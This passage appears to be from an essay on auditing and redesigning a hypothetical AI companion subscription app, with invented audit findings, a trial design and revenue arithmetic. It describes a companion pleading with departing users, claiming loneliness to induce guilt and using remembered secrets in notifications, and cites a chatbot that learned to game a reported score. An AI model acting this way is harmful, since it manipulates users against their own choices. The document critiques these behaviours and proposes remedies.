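### Auditing an imaginary subscription app

Suppose an app called Wren charges $10 a month and trains its companion to increase daily minutes. An auditor would first examine Wren's training rewards, staff targets and instructions to the model. The auditor would then send the same 200 goodbye messages from new accounts and from accounts with a month of history, since a companion might plead more with users it has talked to before. The auditor could then have simulated users talk to Wren over several weeks, mentioning their friends less and less, to see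 how it responds. The invented findings below lead to a redesign.

| Audit finding | Redesign | Outcome to track |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards longer use | Remove minutes from the reward and grade replies for honesty and usefulness | Gap between the time people spend and the time they want to spend |
| 40% of replies to goodbyes plead or tempt | Reply once, then stop | Whether people feel obliged to stay |
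| The companion says it was lonely overnight | Keep the warmth, drop the suffering | Guilt and distress when away from the app |
| It takes the user's side in every quarrel | Acknowledge the hurt and ask about the other person's view | Conflict and contact with the people involved |
| Users lose a streak if they miss a day | Replace streaks with limits that users choose | Failed attempts to cut down |
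| It uses remembered secrets in notifications | Ask about plans with friends, and let users delete memories | Time with others, and the number of people they can turn to |
| Updates change its personality overnight | Give notice, offer a preview and let users export their history | Distress after the change |

Wren's developers should not add loneliness scores to its training reward. The companion might then learn to talk people into reporting less loneliness, much as the travel-booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiment learned to talk customers out of their trips. Outside researchers could collect the scores and use them only to judge the finished product. They should ask specifically about contact with other people, so that users don't count Wren as a friend.

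To find out whether the redesign works, Wren could randomly assign new applicants to the old version, the new version or a six-month waiting list. The waiting list would reveal any harm that the two versions have in common. Detecting an effect of 0.06 SD, the size that the French team planned for, requires this many people in each group:

n = 2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 4,400

That is about 13,000 people, before allowing for dropout. Researchers would need to survey them after one, three and six months, including everyone who cancels. Someone who leaves because they have made friends is a success for the design, but Wren's accounts would show only a lost customer, just as they would for someone who leaves in distress.

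### Adults' choices and the cost of restraint

Long hours of use do not by themselves justify interference by a companion. Adults spend whole weekends on novels and video games, and many would resent a companion that kept telling them to go outside. Askell and Carlsmith count paternalism and moralising as forms of disrespect. On Character.AI, intensive users who came for reasons other than company had higher well-being than lighter users.

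Measuring the gap between actual and intended use addresses this objection better than a fixed limit does. Someone who wants two hours a day with Wren and spends two hours has no gap. Someone who wants half an hour but spends 75 minutes has a gap of 45 minutes, and an offer to set a limit would help them do what they already want. But people may claim to want less out of embarrassment, and someone who is deeply dependent may want every minute, so Wren would also need to look at distress and lost contact. Pleading with a user who says goodbye is easier to judge, because the user has already chosen to leave.

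Restraint can cost money even when users pay a flat fee. Suppose each minute costs Wren a tenth of a cent in computing, and the redesign cuts average use from 60 to 40 minutes a day. Over a 30-day month, the cost per subscriber falls from $1.80 to $1.20, so the margin rises from $8.20 to $8.80. But suppose that monthly cancellations also rise from 8% to 10%, which shortens the average subscription from 12.5 months to 10:

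old design: $8.20 × 12.5 = $102.50 per subscriber

new design: $8.80 × 10 = $88.00 per subscriber

Wren would lose $14.50 per subscriber, or about 14%. It would break even if cancellations rose to only about 8.6%. The result depends on whether people stay because they value Wren or because they find it hard to leave. A company can learn which only by making it easy to leave.

Competition makes the loss harder to accept. After Chinese companies removed characters from their assistants, specialised companion apps advertised to the displaced users. If Wren alone stopped pleading with users to stay, its rivals could gain the subscribers it lost. A rule for all companies would remove that advantage, though each would still lose the revenue from people who had wanted to leave.
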